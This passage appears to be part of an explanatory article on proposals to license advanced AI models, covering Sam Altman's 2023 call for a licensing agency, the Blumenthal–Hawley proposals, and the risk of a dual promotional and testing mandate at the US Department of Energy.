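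Proposals to license AI models the way governments license drugs or nuclear reactors raise the same organisational questions. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that the US create a new agency to license the most capable models. A licensing agency can have conflicting goals even if nobody asks it to promote the industry. Biber notes that the US drug regulator must make sure new medicines are safe, which takes time, and get them to patients quickly.

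In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to issue such licences, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff. Their 2025 bill would instead put the Department of Energy in charge of compulsory testing, which avoids creating a new agency. But the department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role and now runs programmes to develop AI for science, so the testers would need their own leadership and budget to avoid another dual mandate.
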